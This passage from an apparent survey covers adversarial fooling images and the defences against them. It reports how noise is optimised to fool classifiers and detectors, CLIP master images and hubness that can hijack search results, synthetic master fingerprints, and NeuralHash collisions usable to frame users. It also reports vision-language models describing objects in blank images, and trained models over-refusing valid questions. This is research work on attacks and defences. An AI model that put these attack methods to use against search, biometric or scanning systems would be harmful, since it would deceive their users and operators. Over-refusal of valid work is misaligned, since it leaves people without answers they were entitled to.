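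$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\mathrm{CE}}(y_i, f(x_i)) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{\lVert u - Z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_{l}\, \log p_l(u)\Big]$$

Here $u$ can be any image whose pixel values each differ from those of $Z$ by at most $\epsilon$, which was 0.3. Finding the exact worst case is too hard, so the training procedure approximates it:

1. Draw a noise image.
2. Follow the gradient of the log confidence for 40 steps of 0.0075, which is just far enough to cover the full 0.3.
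3. After each step, move any pixel that has gone too far back to the limit.
4. Update the weights to lower the confidence at the image the search has found.

This method is similar to adversarial training, but it starts from noise instead of photographs and trains the classifier to give low confidence instead of a correct label. Each update needs many extra gradient calculations. The two loss terms rarely conflict, because a real photograph is extremely unlikely to lie within 0.3 per pixel of random noise.

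Hein and colleagues made their training noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. They tested each trained network on new noise made the same way and on noise optimised against that network in a 200-step search.

| Dataset | Training | Test error | Mean confidence, plain noise | Mean confidence, optimised noise |
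|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.51% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | CEDA | 0.74% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| MNIST | ACET | 0.66% | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 3.53% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | CEDA | 3.50% | 10.0% | 94.6% |
| SVHN | ACET | 3.52% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 8.87% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CEDA | 8.87% | 10.0% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 8.44% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
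| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 31.97% | 61.4% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CEDA | 32.74% | 1.0% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 32.24% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

On plain noise, both methods' confidence was close to the lowest possible, which is 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. On optimised noise, CEDA still gave high confidence on every dataset except MNIST, while ACET's confidence stayed low on all four. Neither method changed the test error by more than 0.8 percentage points.

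The ACET result covers noise that starts from the same source as the training noise and stays within the distance used in training. Hein and colleagues also tested ACET on a kind of noise not used in training, the scaled and clipped uniform noise that had fooled the ordinary networks almost every time. The share of these images that got more than 95% confidence was 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-100, 3.4% on CIFAR-10, and 50.2% on SVHN, even though the SVHN network had scored almost perfectly in the main test.

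ACET's results on unfamiliar photographs were also mixed. It cut the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on pictures of house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3%, but left its confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs at 76.4%. It also lowered the network's confidence on perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures from 100% to 63.3%, though the network had never trained on such pictures.

### Guarantees for whole regions

An attack that fails may simply have searched badly. A guarantee rules out high confidence for every image in a region, whether or not anyone knows how to find it. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained one by combining an ordinary classifier with two probability densities. One describes how common an image is among the training pictures, and the other how common it is among pictures in general, for which they used 80 Million Tiny Images,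 a large collection of small photographs. If $r$ is the first density divided by the second, $q_y$ is the classifier's probability for class $y$, and there are $M$ classes, the combined model gives class $y$ the probability

$$p_y = \frac{r\, q_y + 1/M}{r + 1}$$

If a ten-class classifier is completely certain of its label and the image is 100 times as common among the training pictures as among other pictures, the combined confidence is 99.1%. It falls to 55% if the image is equally common in both, and to 10.9% if it is 100 times as common among other pictures. The densities change the model's confidence but never which class comes first.

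Each density is a sum of 100 bell curves, and training keeps every curve in the second density at least twice as wide as the widest in the first. Narrow curves fall faster than wide ones, so far from the training pictures $r$ approaches zero and the confidence in every class approaches $1/M$. This holds even if the classifier is a ReLU network, whose own confidence would approach 100%. The method gives ReLU classifiers a guarantee like the one for radial-basis networks, but it requires building and fitting the densities.

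The second guarantee covers a ball around a chosen image. To bound $r$ in a ball of radius $R$, Meinke and Hein calculate as if the image could move $R$ closer to the centre of every training curve and $R$ further from the centre of every other curve at the same time. No single move can do all of this, so the true maximum of $r$ can't exceed this bound. For uniform noise images, they used the largest ball in which the confidence provably stays below 11% for ten classes, which requires $r$ to stay below about 1/89. They also checked that none of these balls contained a training or test picture.

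Test error rose only slightly on most datasets, from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and by 0.1 percentage points on MNIST and SVHN. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 23.3% to 25.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the method works without loss in test accuracy.

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) wanted guarantees that also hold around unfamiliar photographs, where the density model gives little protection. They used interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with a range and calculates the resulting range for every unit. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 0.5 and 0.3 has a value of 0.7. If each input is uncertain by 0.1, the value can range from 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 to 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. Repeating this through all the layers gives an upper bound on each class's lead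 over every other class. If there are ten classes and none can lead another by more than 1 logit, no class's confidence can exceed $1/(1 + 9e^{-1})$, or about 23%.

The GOOD training procedure limits how far one class's score can lead another's on images from outside the classes and on slightly altered versions of them. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on MNIST, 0.03 on SVHN and 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the last being about two and a half brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The results are reported as AUC, the chance that a random test image from the real classes gets a higher confidence than a random outside image. AUC is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for guessing. The guaranteed AUC is calculated by assigning each outside image the highest confidence that the bounds allow.

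With uniform noise as the outside images, the guaranteed AUC was 100.0% on MNIST, 99.8% on SVHN and 99.0% on CIFAR-10. It was much lower for photographs that resemble the training data. On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the outside set, the guaranteed AUC was 54.2%, slightly better than guessing, and the ordinary AUC fell from 84.3% to 70.0%. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this drop to outside training images that showed CIFAR-10 classes. A milder version, which skipped the guarantee for the hardest 20% of outside images in each batch, raised the ordinary AUC to 85.6% but lowered the guaranteed AUC to 42.3%.

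Accuracy changed little, falling from 99.4% to 98.7% on MNIST, rising from 95.5% to 96.3% on SVHN, and staying at 90.1% on CIFAR-10. An earlier network that used the same kind of bounds to guarantee correct labels on perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures had 71.2% accuracy. The difference is probably because a network can give a flat response to noise, but near real pictures it must still tell the classes apart. However, these were plain convolutional networks, and the ordinary ResNet-18 in Meinke and Hein's tests was already 94.4% accurate on CIFAR-10.

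*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combined two kinds of guarantee, limiting the classifier's confidence near individual images from outside the training distribution and keeping it low far from the training data. The paper reports almost no loss in accuracy or in ordinary detection of unfamiliar images.

None of these regions comes close to covering all possible noise. A ball that allows changes of 0.01 per pixel excludes any image with even one pixel changed by more. The greedy pixel search typically replaces about 600 to 1,800 pixels of a black canvas with random values, so a guarantee for the ball around the canvas would not apply to the finished image.

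### An extra class that wins far away

An ordinary extra class gives no guarantee far from the data, because its logit grows in a straight line like the others and any class may grow fastest. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, changed how the extra logit grows. If $G(x)$ is the list of features that reaches the last layer, the logits are

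$$z_c = w_c^\top G(x) + b_c \qquad \text{and} \qquad z_{\text{extra}} = w_{\text{extra}}^\top G(x)^2 + b_{\text{extra}}$$

where the square applies to each feature separately and every weight in $w_{\text{extra}}$ is positive. As the features grow, the squared term eventually overtakes the others. Rashid and colleagues proved that for almost every input to a ReLU network, under a mild condition like the one in the earlier ReLU theorem, the extra class wins if the input is scaled up far enough.

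The extra class may take the lead only at a very large distance. Suppose a single feature has size $t$, the ordinary class has a logit of $5t$, and the extra class has a logit of $0.01t^2$. At $t = 100$ the ordinary class leads by 500 to 100, and the extra class takes the lead only beyond $t = 500$. The proof doesn't establish whether the extra class takes the lead within the range of real pixel values.

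To test far-away inputs, Rashid and colleagues multiplied uniform noise by 10,000, which puts its values well outside the range an image file can hold. They set each detector to accept 95% of real test pictures and measured how much of the noise it accepted. The new method accepted none on any of five datasets, while an ordinary network accepted at least 99.4%. A network with an ordinary extra class accepted an average of 20% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on SVHN over five training runs. The reported spread suggests that each run either rejected or accepted nearly all of the noise.

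The squared term made little difference for images within the normal pixel range. Averaged over six outside datasets, including plain and smoothed noise, the CIFAR-10 network accepted 6.0% of the images with the new method and 5.7% with an ordinary extra class. A standard network accepted 51.1%. None of these images had been optimised to fool the networks, and Rashid and colleagues left training on adversarial examples to future work.

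### Networks that compare images with whole prototypes

Noise can fool an ordinary network when many weak matches add up. In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) studied a network that can almost eliminate the effect of weak matches. The network compares an image with 2,000 learned patterns, called memories, and raises each positive match score to a power $n$ before combining them.

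Suppose one memory matches with a score of 1 and a hundred others match with 0.8. If the scores are raised to the power $n = 2$, the weaker matches add up to 64 and outweigh the best one. At $n = 30$ they add up to only 0.12. Training with a low power therefore turns the memories into fragments that several digits share, while with a high power most of them come to look like whole digits.

Krotov and Hopfield trained MNIST networks with powers of 2, 3, 20 and 30. Starting from Gaussian noise, they followed the gradient towards each digit to make 1,000 images against each network. The images made against the two low-power networks looked like speckled noise. Both of those networks classified them with confidence, but the networks with powers of 20 and 30 gave them an average confidence of about 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes.

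In that comparison, the attacker had optimised the noise against a different network. When the search targeted the high-power networks directly, it produced pictures that look like handwritten digits, so a confident answer was reasonable. Every step had the same length, so small gradients alone could not have stalled the search. But this was only one kind of search, and attacks on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier had also produced recognisable pictures before a better attack fooled it. Nobody has shown that a search that starts from a black canvas, or one that changes single pixels, would also end in a digit.

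The error rate again rose only slightly, from 1.51% at a power of 2 to 1.80% at a power of 30. Krotov and Hopfield suggest running a high-power network alongside a more accurate one and discarding any input that the high-power network classifies with low confidence. Raising the power inside an ordinary deep network helped less, so other parts of the design must matter too. All of these results are for MNIST, where a whole digit makes a good template. Photographs of one kind of object vary much more in position, pose and background, which would make whole-image templates harder to use.

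### Detectors under attack

A separate detector can screen images before anyone relies on the classifier's answer. Meinke and Hein tested several detectors on plain uniform noise and then on noise optimised against each detector. The optimisation started from 200 noise images per dataset, ran for 500 steps from each of 50 random starting points, and had to stay inside the balls where their own model's confidence is provably low.

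The methods tested include a deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of five networks. ODIN adjusts the image with one gradient step and rescales the logits before measuring confidence. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal features are from those typical of each class. Outlier Exposure works like CEDA but trains on other photographs instead of noise. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10.

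| Method | Plain noise | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 96.8% | 0.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 96.6% | 0.0% |
| ODIN | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Meinke and Hein's model | 100.0% | 100.0% |

An AUC of zero means the optimised noise scored as more genuine than practically every real test picture. The first five methods also failed on the other four datasets, where optimisation could make all 200 noise images score better than the median real picture. ACET failed on 3.0% of the noise images on SVHN and 3.5% on CIFAR-100. A detector's high score on plain noise is therefore almost useless for predicting how it will do against an attacker.

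The test favours Meinke and Hein's model because the attacker could search only the region defined by that model's guarantee. Bitterwolf and colleagues instead limited the attack to a change of at most 0.01 per pixel on CIFAR-10. Starting from uniform noise, the attack lowered the AUC of Outlier Exposure from 98.7% to 75.7% and that of ACET from 99.7% to 98.9%, while Meinke and Hein's model stayed at 100.0%. When the attack started from unfamiliar photographs in CIFAR-100, Meinke and Hein's model fell from 93.0% to 23.3%, and ACET fell from 90.7% to 74.5%.

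Even the ACET figures may be too favourable. On noise, every unit in some layer of a network can be switched off at once. All the gradients are then zero, so a gradient attack has no direction in which to change the image, even though a high-confidence image may be nearby. Bitterwolf and colleagues used several starting points and also tried images optimised against other models. Some defences would have looked much stronger without those transferred images, and the researchers warn that their own attacks may still have missed some weaknesses.

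## Noise inputs against image-text models and matching systems

Adding a rubbish class, or spreading confidence evenly over the classes, only works for a system with a list of classes. Image search engines and fingerprint readers don't have one. They turn each input into an embedding or a similar code and measure how close it is to another, so the attacker needs a high similarity score rather than a wrong label.

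CLIP is the best-known system of this kind for pictures and text. One network turns an image $x$ into an embedding $g(x)$, and a second turns a caption $c$ into an embedding $f(c)$ of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x, c) = \frac{g(x) \cdot f(c)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert f(c) \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The scores for different captions don't have to sum to a fixed total, so a single image can score highly for any number of captions. Under softmax, by contrast, no image can have more than 50% confidence in two classes at once.

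### One image for many captions

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for images that maximised the lowest score across a given set of captions. Maximising the average score instead could have produced an image that matched a few captions very well and the rest badly.

The first attack targeted the titles and artists of ten famous paintings. CLIP gave each real painting a score between 0.27 and 0.33 for its own title, and gave random noise at most 0.18 for any of the titles. Gradient steps from a random start produced an unrecognisable image that scored 0.54 or 0.55 for all ten titles, so a CLIP search for the Mona Lisa would rank this image above the real painting.

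A black-box version used an evolutionary search over the inputs of an image decoder. It needed roughly 560,000 queries and scored only 0.32 to 0.38, about the same as the paintings or slightly higher. A third version started from an existing picture and changed each pixel value by at most 15 of 255 brightness levels. The result scored 0.45 to 0.49 but still resembled the original picture, so it is closer to a perturbation attack than to a fooling image.

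Freiberger and colleagues then made images for 25 ImageNet classes at once and compared them with the 1,250 validation photographs of those classes. The gradient image outscored all but one of the photographs, and the black-box image outscored all but 26. On captions for the other 975 classes, which the search had not used, the gradient image still outscored 87.3% of the photographs on average.

They attribute this to the modality gap. CLIP places images and captions in separate regions of the embedding space, so even a well-matched pair scores only about 0.3. This leaves room for one embedding to match many captions equally well. If ten unrelated captions have embeddings at right angles to each other, an embedding that points in their average direction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, with each of them, which is as high as a real painting's score for its own title. If every pair of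 captions has a cosine of 0.5, the figure rises to 0.74. Ordinary pictures have embeddings outside that region, but a search over pixel values can find images whose embeddings get part of the way there.

If the gap between image and caption embeddings causes the vulnerability, narrowing it should help. Freiberger and colleagues moved the two sets of embeddings towards each other, each by a quarter of the distance between their centres. Their existing fooling images then outscored only 1% to 3% of the real photographs, but the best image from new searches against the altered model outscored 63.2%. The change therefore protects well against existing images but only partly against an attacker who makes new ones for the altered model.

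A separate network trained to detect the images made from existing pictures was 99.01% accurate. However, the test images came from the same procedure as the training images, and detectors of unusual inputs have often failed once an attacker optimised against them. Two newer image-text models, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable to the attack.

In a search engine, a single image of this kind could displace the real results for many queries. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) measured this with images optimised on 100 random queries. One image ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries, whereas no natural result did so for more than 102. The method can start from any picture, so the image it produces need not look like noise. The tests also covered an image search system built by Pinecone, a database company.

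Freiberger and colleagues describe hypothetical attacks that could use such images to censor topics, promote products or make a search engine useless. A person who saw static at the top of the results would know that something was wrong, but the attack would already have pushed the real results down. Many image databases also collect pictures from the web without anyone looking at them.

### Questions about blank and noisy images

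Vision-language models take an image and a question and write an answer. The question alone often suggests an answer. If someone shows a model a black square and asks where the tumour is, and the model describes a tumour, the description may come entirely from the question. A test with plain noise or a blank image therefore measures what the model answers by default. A test with optimised images would measure how far an attacker can steer the answer, but none of the tests below use them.

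In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models 300 questions about whether an object was present in a photograph. In one version of the test, the models could answer "unknown" as well as "yes" or "no". The noisy images blended 75% random noise with 25% of the original photograph, so a faint picture remained. The "no image" condition used an all-black image.

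| Model | "Unknown" under noise | "Unknown" on black | Accuracy under noise without the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 81% | 0% | 60% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 0% | 54% |
| Molmo-7B | 16% | 0% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3% | 0% | 65% |
| InternVL3-8B | 1% | 11% | 71% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 71% |

The last column suggests that the differences in the first reflect how well the models could answer, rather than how cautious they were. The two models that usually chose "unknown" were also the two least accurate when they had to answer, so declining was reasonable. The models that almost never chose it were right about 65% to 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, because they could still make out some of the photograph.

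Most of the models answered "no" to nearly every question about the black images. Lan and colleagues count this as wrong whenever the original photograph contained the object, but "no" is a reasonable answer because the black image doesn't contain it. Gemma's answers were less reasonable, since it said "yes" to about 36% of the questions.

Open questions make the failure clearer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, took 1,000 questions about medical scans, documents and other pictures and replaced each picture with a black one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 73.9% of the questions as if the picture were there. Asked where the colon was most prominent, it placed it in the upper right quadrant of the black image. (Another AI model judged the answers, and a check against human labels showed that it overestimated the failures.)

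Ahmed and colleagues note that ordinary training never penalises such answers, because every training question comes with a suitable picture. Image classifiers have the same problem, and the remedy, extra training on unsuitable images, has similar limits. After training on questions paired with blank and mismatched images, the model answered only 0.4% of questions about black images, but it also refused to answer 14.8% of questions about valid images, up from 2.6%. When the extra training used only blank images, the model rejected every blank image but still answered 91.6% of questions about an unrelated picture, because it had learned to recognise blank images without learning to check whether a picture supported an answer.

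The wording of a prompt can affect a model's answer more than the image does. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) showed models patches of a single colour and asked them to choose between human, animal, cartoon, alien and other. Qwen2-VL-2B chose "human" for all 400 patches when the prompt described the first category as "a human face", but it never chose "human" when the prompt listed only the category names. When simply asked to describe 20 of the patches, it described a person every time. LLaVA-1.5 never chose "human" under the first prompt, but always did when the prompt added that the picture might contain a face-like pattern.

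A default answer could be dangerous in a system that acts on it. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested models that choose driving actions from a camera image. SmolVLM, a small model, kept the same action in 90.3% of cases when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but in only 9.7% when it received no image. Its choice depended far more on whether it received an image than on what the image showed. Among larger models given noise in place of the road, Qwen2.5-VL-72B kept its action 39.6% of the time and MiniCPM-V-4.5 never did.

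The closest evidence for leading commercial models comes from tests with a missing image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images without supplying them. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) offered "no image was provided" as an answer. GPT-5.4 chose it every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 chose it only 32.1% of the time. Neither test used noise, and a model that detects a missing image might still describe objects in an image of static.

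Older commercial models have been tested on noise, but only when it was added to real photographs. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to state their confidence as photographs were increasingly degraded. Accuracy fell faster than confidence. GPT-4V correctly found the tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After some noise was added, it reported nothing unusual, also with 95% confidence.

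### Fingerprints that match many people

A fingerprint reader compares a new print with stored ones and accepts it if the similarity passes a threshold. Phones have small sensors that capture only part of a finger, so they store several partial prints and accept a match with any of them. An attacker can use any print that matches one of these, even if it isn't a copy of the owner's.

For *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to generate fingerprint images from 100 input numbers, then used an evolutionary search to find the numbers whose print matched the most people. The search could use a commercial matcher, VeriFinger, as a black box. They tested the results on 12 partial prints from each of 360 people not included in the search. The table shows how many of these people a single synthetic print matched. The false match rate is the share of comparisons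 between different people's prints that the matcher wrongly accepts, so a lower rate means stricter security.

| Matcher | 0.01% false match rate | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFinger (used in the search) | 1.1% | 22.5% | 76.7% |
| Bozorth3 | 0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Innovatrics | 0.8% | 3.6% | 25.3% |

These figures should be compared with those for an ordinary print that also gets 12 chances to match each person. At a false match rate of 0.1%, such a print would match about 1.2% of people if the 12 comparisons were independent. The synthetic print matched 22.5%, about 19 times as many. Against the two matchers that the search had not used, it matched only two or three times as many people as an ordinary print would. Bontrager and colleagues put the advantage at about 30 times for Bozorth3 and 10 times for Innovatrics, but they appear not to have accounted for the 12 chances.

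When the researchers gave the matchers random noise, the software found none of the ridge endings and forks it uses to compare prints, so noise would not have worked. The successful images resemble fooling images in that they belong to nobody on the list, but people would still recognise them as fingerprints, although some are distorted.

Bontrager and colleagues gave their images directly to matching software. An attacker with a stolen phone would have to turn the image into a physical object that the sensor could read, and the object might lose the details that made the image match. Some sensors also check for signs of a living finger, and phones usually limit the number of attempts. The researchers didn't test these obstacles, and they reported no case of a criminal using such a print.

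### Images with a chosen hash

Perceptual hashing reduces an image to a short code, called a hash, that should stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the image. Services use it to find copies of known illegal pictures without comparing the pictures themselves. In 2021 Apple announced NeuralHash, which would have checked photographs being uploaded to iCloud against a database of child sexual abuse material.

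NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn an image into 128 numbers, which it treats as a point in space. Each of the hash's 96 bits records which side of a different plane the point falls on. If the bits behaved like independent coin flips, two unrelated images would share a hash once in $2^{96}$ comparisons. The 1.3 million ImageNet photographs form about 800 billion pairs, so the chance of even one accidental match would be around one in $10^{17}$. Yet *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on users' devices, cites a report of natural matches in ImageNet.

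According to *Bugs in our Pockets*, anonymous people had made several images with the same hash as a chosen picture within 48 hours of the NeuralHash code's publication. The paper notes that scanning on the user's device makes such matches easier to produce, because an attacker can test the system repeatedly and perhaps extract the network. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) links the weakness to near-linear behaviour, which Goodfellow's group had also blamed for the mistakes of image classifiers.

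In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues measured how reliably such an attack works. They used the hashes of 20,580 dog pictures as a harmless stand-in for the real database. They then altered 10,000 ordinary photographs, each to match the dog hash nearest its own, and 90.8% matched exactly. Most of the altered photographs showed some patches of colour, often hard to notice. The researchers chose to keep the photographs looking normal, but the hash comparison doesn't require this, so an attacker who didn't care about appearance would have more freedom.

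Struppek and colleagues describe two ways to misuse such images. Someone could send them to an innocent person whose device would then report a match, or spread so many that false alarms overwhelm the system. Human review would weaken the first attack, since a reviewer would see a harmless picture, but it would make the second more effective, since reviewers would have to check the false alarms. An attacker would need hashes from the real database, which users' devices hold only in encrypted form. A government that controls the database would not have this problem, and could use matching images to identify people who share political material.

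The researchers inferred these risks from laboratory results and documented no attack on a real user. Apple dropped the plan in 2022, before it began scanning users' photographs.

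## What people see in fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues described their static images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". The definition of a fooling image depends on such judgements, which usually come from the researchers who made the images. Zhou and Firestone asked members of the public instead, and concluded that people are surprisingly good at working out which label a network gave (*Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 2018; published in *Nature Communications* in 2019).

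### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone told online participants about a machine that names what is in pictures, sometimes with surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer for each picture. Most of the experiments on fooling images used 48 of the patterned images that Nguyen's group had evolved against AlexNet. Each experiment recruited 200 new people, and 161 to 185 remained after the researchers excluded incomplete or very rushed sessions.

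In the first experiment, people chose between AlexNet's label for an image and a label picked at random from the other 47 images. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance, and 98% of participants did better than chance. They tended to reject the network's label for only three of the images.

A random wrong label is often easy to rule out. AlexNet labelled one golden blob a bagel, and colour alone makes "bagel" a better guess than "pinwheel". The second experiment therefore used AlexNet's second choice instead of a random label, which for the blob was "pretzel". People still tended to prefer the first choice for 71% of the images. In the third experiment, people saw all 48 labels at once and chose AlexNet's label more often than chance for 79% of the images.

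Guessing a machine's answer is different from saying what a picture shows, so another version of the experiment didn't mention the machine and asked people "What is this?" The results hardly changed, and people agreed with the machine more often than chance for 81% of the images. But they still had to pick one of the same 48 labels, and couldn't use their own words or answer "nothing".

The last of these experiments used eight images of coloured static, which stayed on the screen throughout. People saw one label at a time, such as "robin", next to five photographs of robins, and picked the image that matched best. Chance performance was one in eight. 81% of people did better than that, and the group as a whole did better on every image. Zhou and Firestone noticed that a close look at the static often reveals a small object-like patch near the centre.

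People also became more accurate as this experiment went on. Zhou and Firestone suggest that familiarity with the images helped. The process of elimination could also have contributed, because anyone who had confidently matched an image to one label could ignore that image for the remaining labels.

### How strong the agreement was

Saying that 88% of people beat chance, as they did when guessing the machine's answer from 48 labels, gives no idea of how often each person agreed with the network. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the agreement was weak. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person guessing blindly matches the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. The probability of $k$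 matches by blind guessing is

$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k} \left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

which gives 37.2% for exactly one match and 26.4% for two or more. A group of blindfolded participants would therefore score 26.4% plus half of 37.2%, or 45%. That is the figure to compare with the 88%. None of the 335 people in the two versions with 48 labels matched the network on even half of the images.

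Dujmović and colleagues also calculated the average agreement in each experiment. The last column of the table adds a rough correction for guessing. If a person knows a share $s$ of the answers and guesses evenly among $n$ options for the rest, the expected agreement is $s + (1-s)/n$, which can be solved for $s$.

| Task | Chance | Average agreement | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 48% |
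| Network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 23% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 2.1% | 10.1% | 8% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 8% |
| Eight static images, match the label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 19% |

For the same 48 images, the corrected figure fell from 48% when people chose between two labels to 8% when they chose among 48 labels. Searching a long list takes more effort, which could explain some of the drop. But someone who sees a bagel in a picture should be able to find "bagel" on either list, so most of the success with two labels probably came from ruling out the wrong one.

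The agreement was also very uneven. One image, labelled "chainlink fence", simply looks like a chain-link fence, and people usually labelled it correctly. An image labelled "computer keyboard" has rows of rectangles, which helped some people. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. (Zhou and Firestone's 79% leaves only about ten such images. The difference probably comes from images that were above chance by too little to be statistically significant.)

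People still did better than chance at guessing AlexNet's labels. When they chose from 48 labels, AlexNet's was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance. But it was the most popular choice for only a quarter of the images.

### Changing the labels and the images

If people rely on colours and simple shapes, they should do much worse when the wrong labels fit those features too. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the 48 images and four labels per image. One image contains a fluorescent orange curve, which AlexNet labels a volcano with more than 99% confidence. One group chose among "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for it, all of which can include a glowing orange shape. A second group saw the same images with random wrong labels.

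People agreed with the classifier's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were similar, where chance was 25%. The researchers picked the similar labels by eye, so they may have chosen unusually difficult alternatives. But people would presumably still label a photograph of a volcano correctly given the same three alternatives, and AlexNet stayed confident with all 999 alternatives available.

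The choice of image mattered even more. Nguyen's group had evolved five images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class. New participants labelled either the best or the worst image for each of ten classes. They did far better than chance on the best images and worse than chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident in both. So a single image that people can decipher is poor evidence that the network has learned the class as people understand it.

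People found very few clues in images made against MNIST classifiers. With ten possible answers, chance agreement was 10%. Average agreement was barely above that for MNIST images drawn by pattern networks and no better than chance for MNIST static, compared with 26% for images evolved against an ImageNet network.

Dujmović and colleagues also generated new noise-like images, using gradient ascent from noise until AlexNet or ResNet-18 assigned each one to a target class with more than 99% confidence. People saw three of these images with five photographs of the target class and had to choose which of the three matched the photographs. They performed at chance overall, and they did not choose correctly significantly more often than chance for any individual image.

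This differs from Zhou and Firestone's result for static, perhaps because the images were made differently. Nguyen's evolved images had to still fool the classifier when cropped, which may have favoured patterns large enough for people to notice. Gradient ascent on a single view has no such requirement. Either way, findings about evolved static don't necessarily apply to static made with gradients.

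Zhou and Firestone suggested that people fail to decipher some adversarial images because their eyesight is limited, rather than because they recognise objects differently from classifiers. This is plausible for very faint perturbations. Dujmović and colleagues reply that limited eyesight can't be the main explanation for fooling images, since the same algorithm produced both the images people could decipher and those they couldn't.

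### Images that fool many networks

Zhou and Firestone also proposed the "knowable noise" conjecture. It predicts that an attack will tend to produce images that people think resemble the target class, if the noise is visible, the images also fool other systems, and the attacked system recognises ordinary pictures as well as people do.

In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 images, from 10,000 evolved ones, that at least nine of ten ImageNet networks labelled the same way, with a median confidence of 92.61%. People again did well at picking the networks' label when the alternatives were random, but when the alternatives were similar, they picked it slightly less often than chance.

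The second test was very demanding because the networks' label had to compete with labels based on what people saw in each image. To find these similar labels, the researchers asked 20 people to name three things that each image looked like, and used the answers to pick ImageNet classes. One of the researchers had also removed any image that really depicted its class, which made high agreement less likely. The result shows that an image can fool many networks even if the target class isn't the first thing people see in it. Such images may still resemble their class in some way, and the above-chance result with random labels supports this weaker claim.

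### Choosing a label and seeing an object

Forcing people to choose one label discards information about their judgments, much as softmax discards information about logits. Suppose a viewer rates how much a picture resembles each class on a scale from 0 to 10. A photograph of a bagel might get 9 for "bagel", 6 for "pretzel" and 5 for "pinwheel", while a golden blob might get 4, 1 and 0. "Bagel" leads by three points both times, so the viewer chooses it both times. The choice shows which class fits best but not whether it fits well enough for the viewer to see a bagel at all.

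Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that their participants truly recognised most of the images, or could have named the target classes without some idea of the options. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. People can distinguish looking like a dog from appearing to be one, but a classifier has to give its best-fitting label in both cases. They therefore suggest that AlexNet may not recognise a bagel in the blob it labels "bagel" any more than people do.

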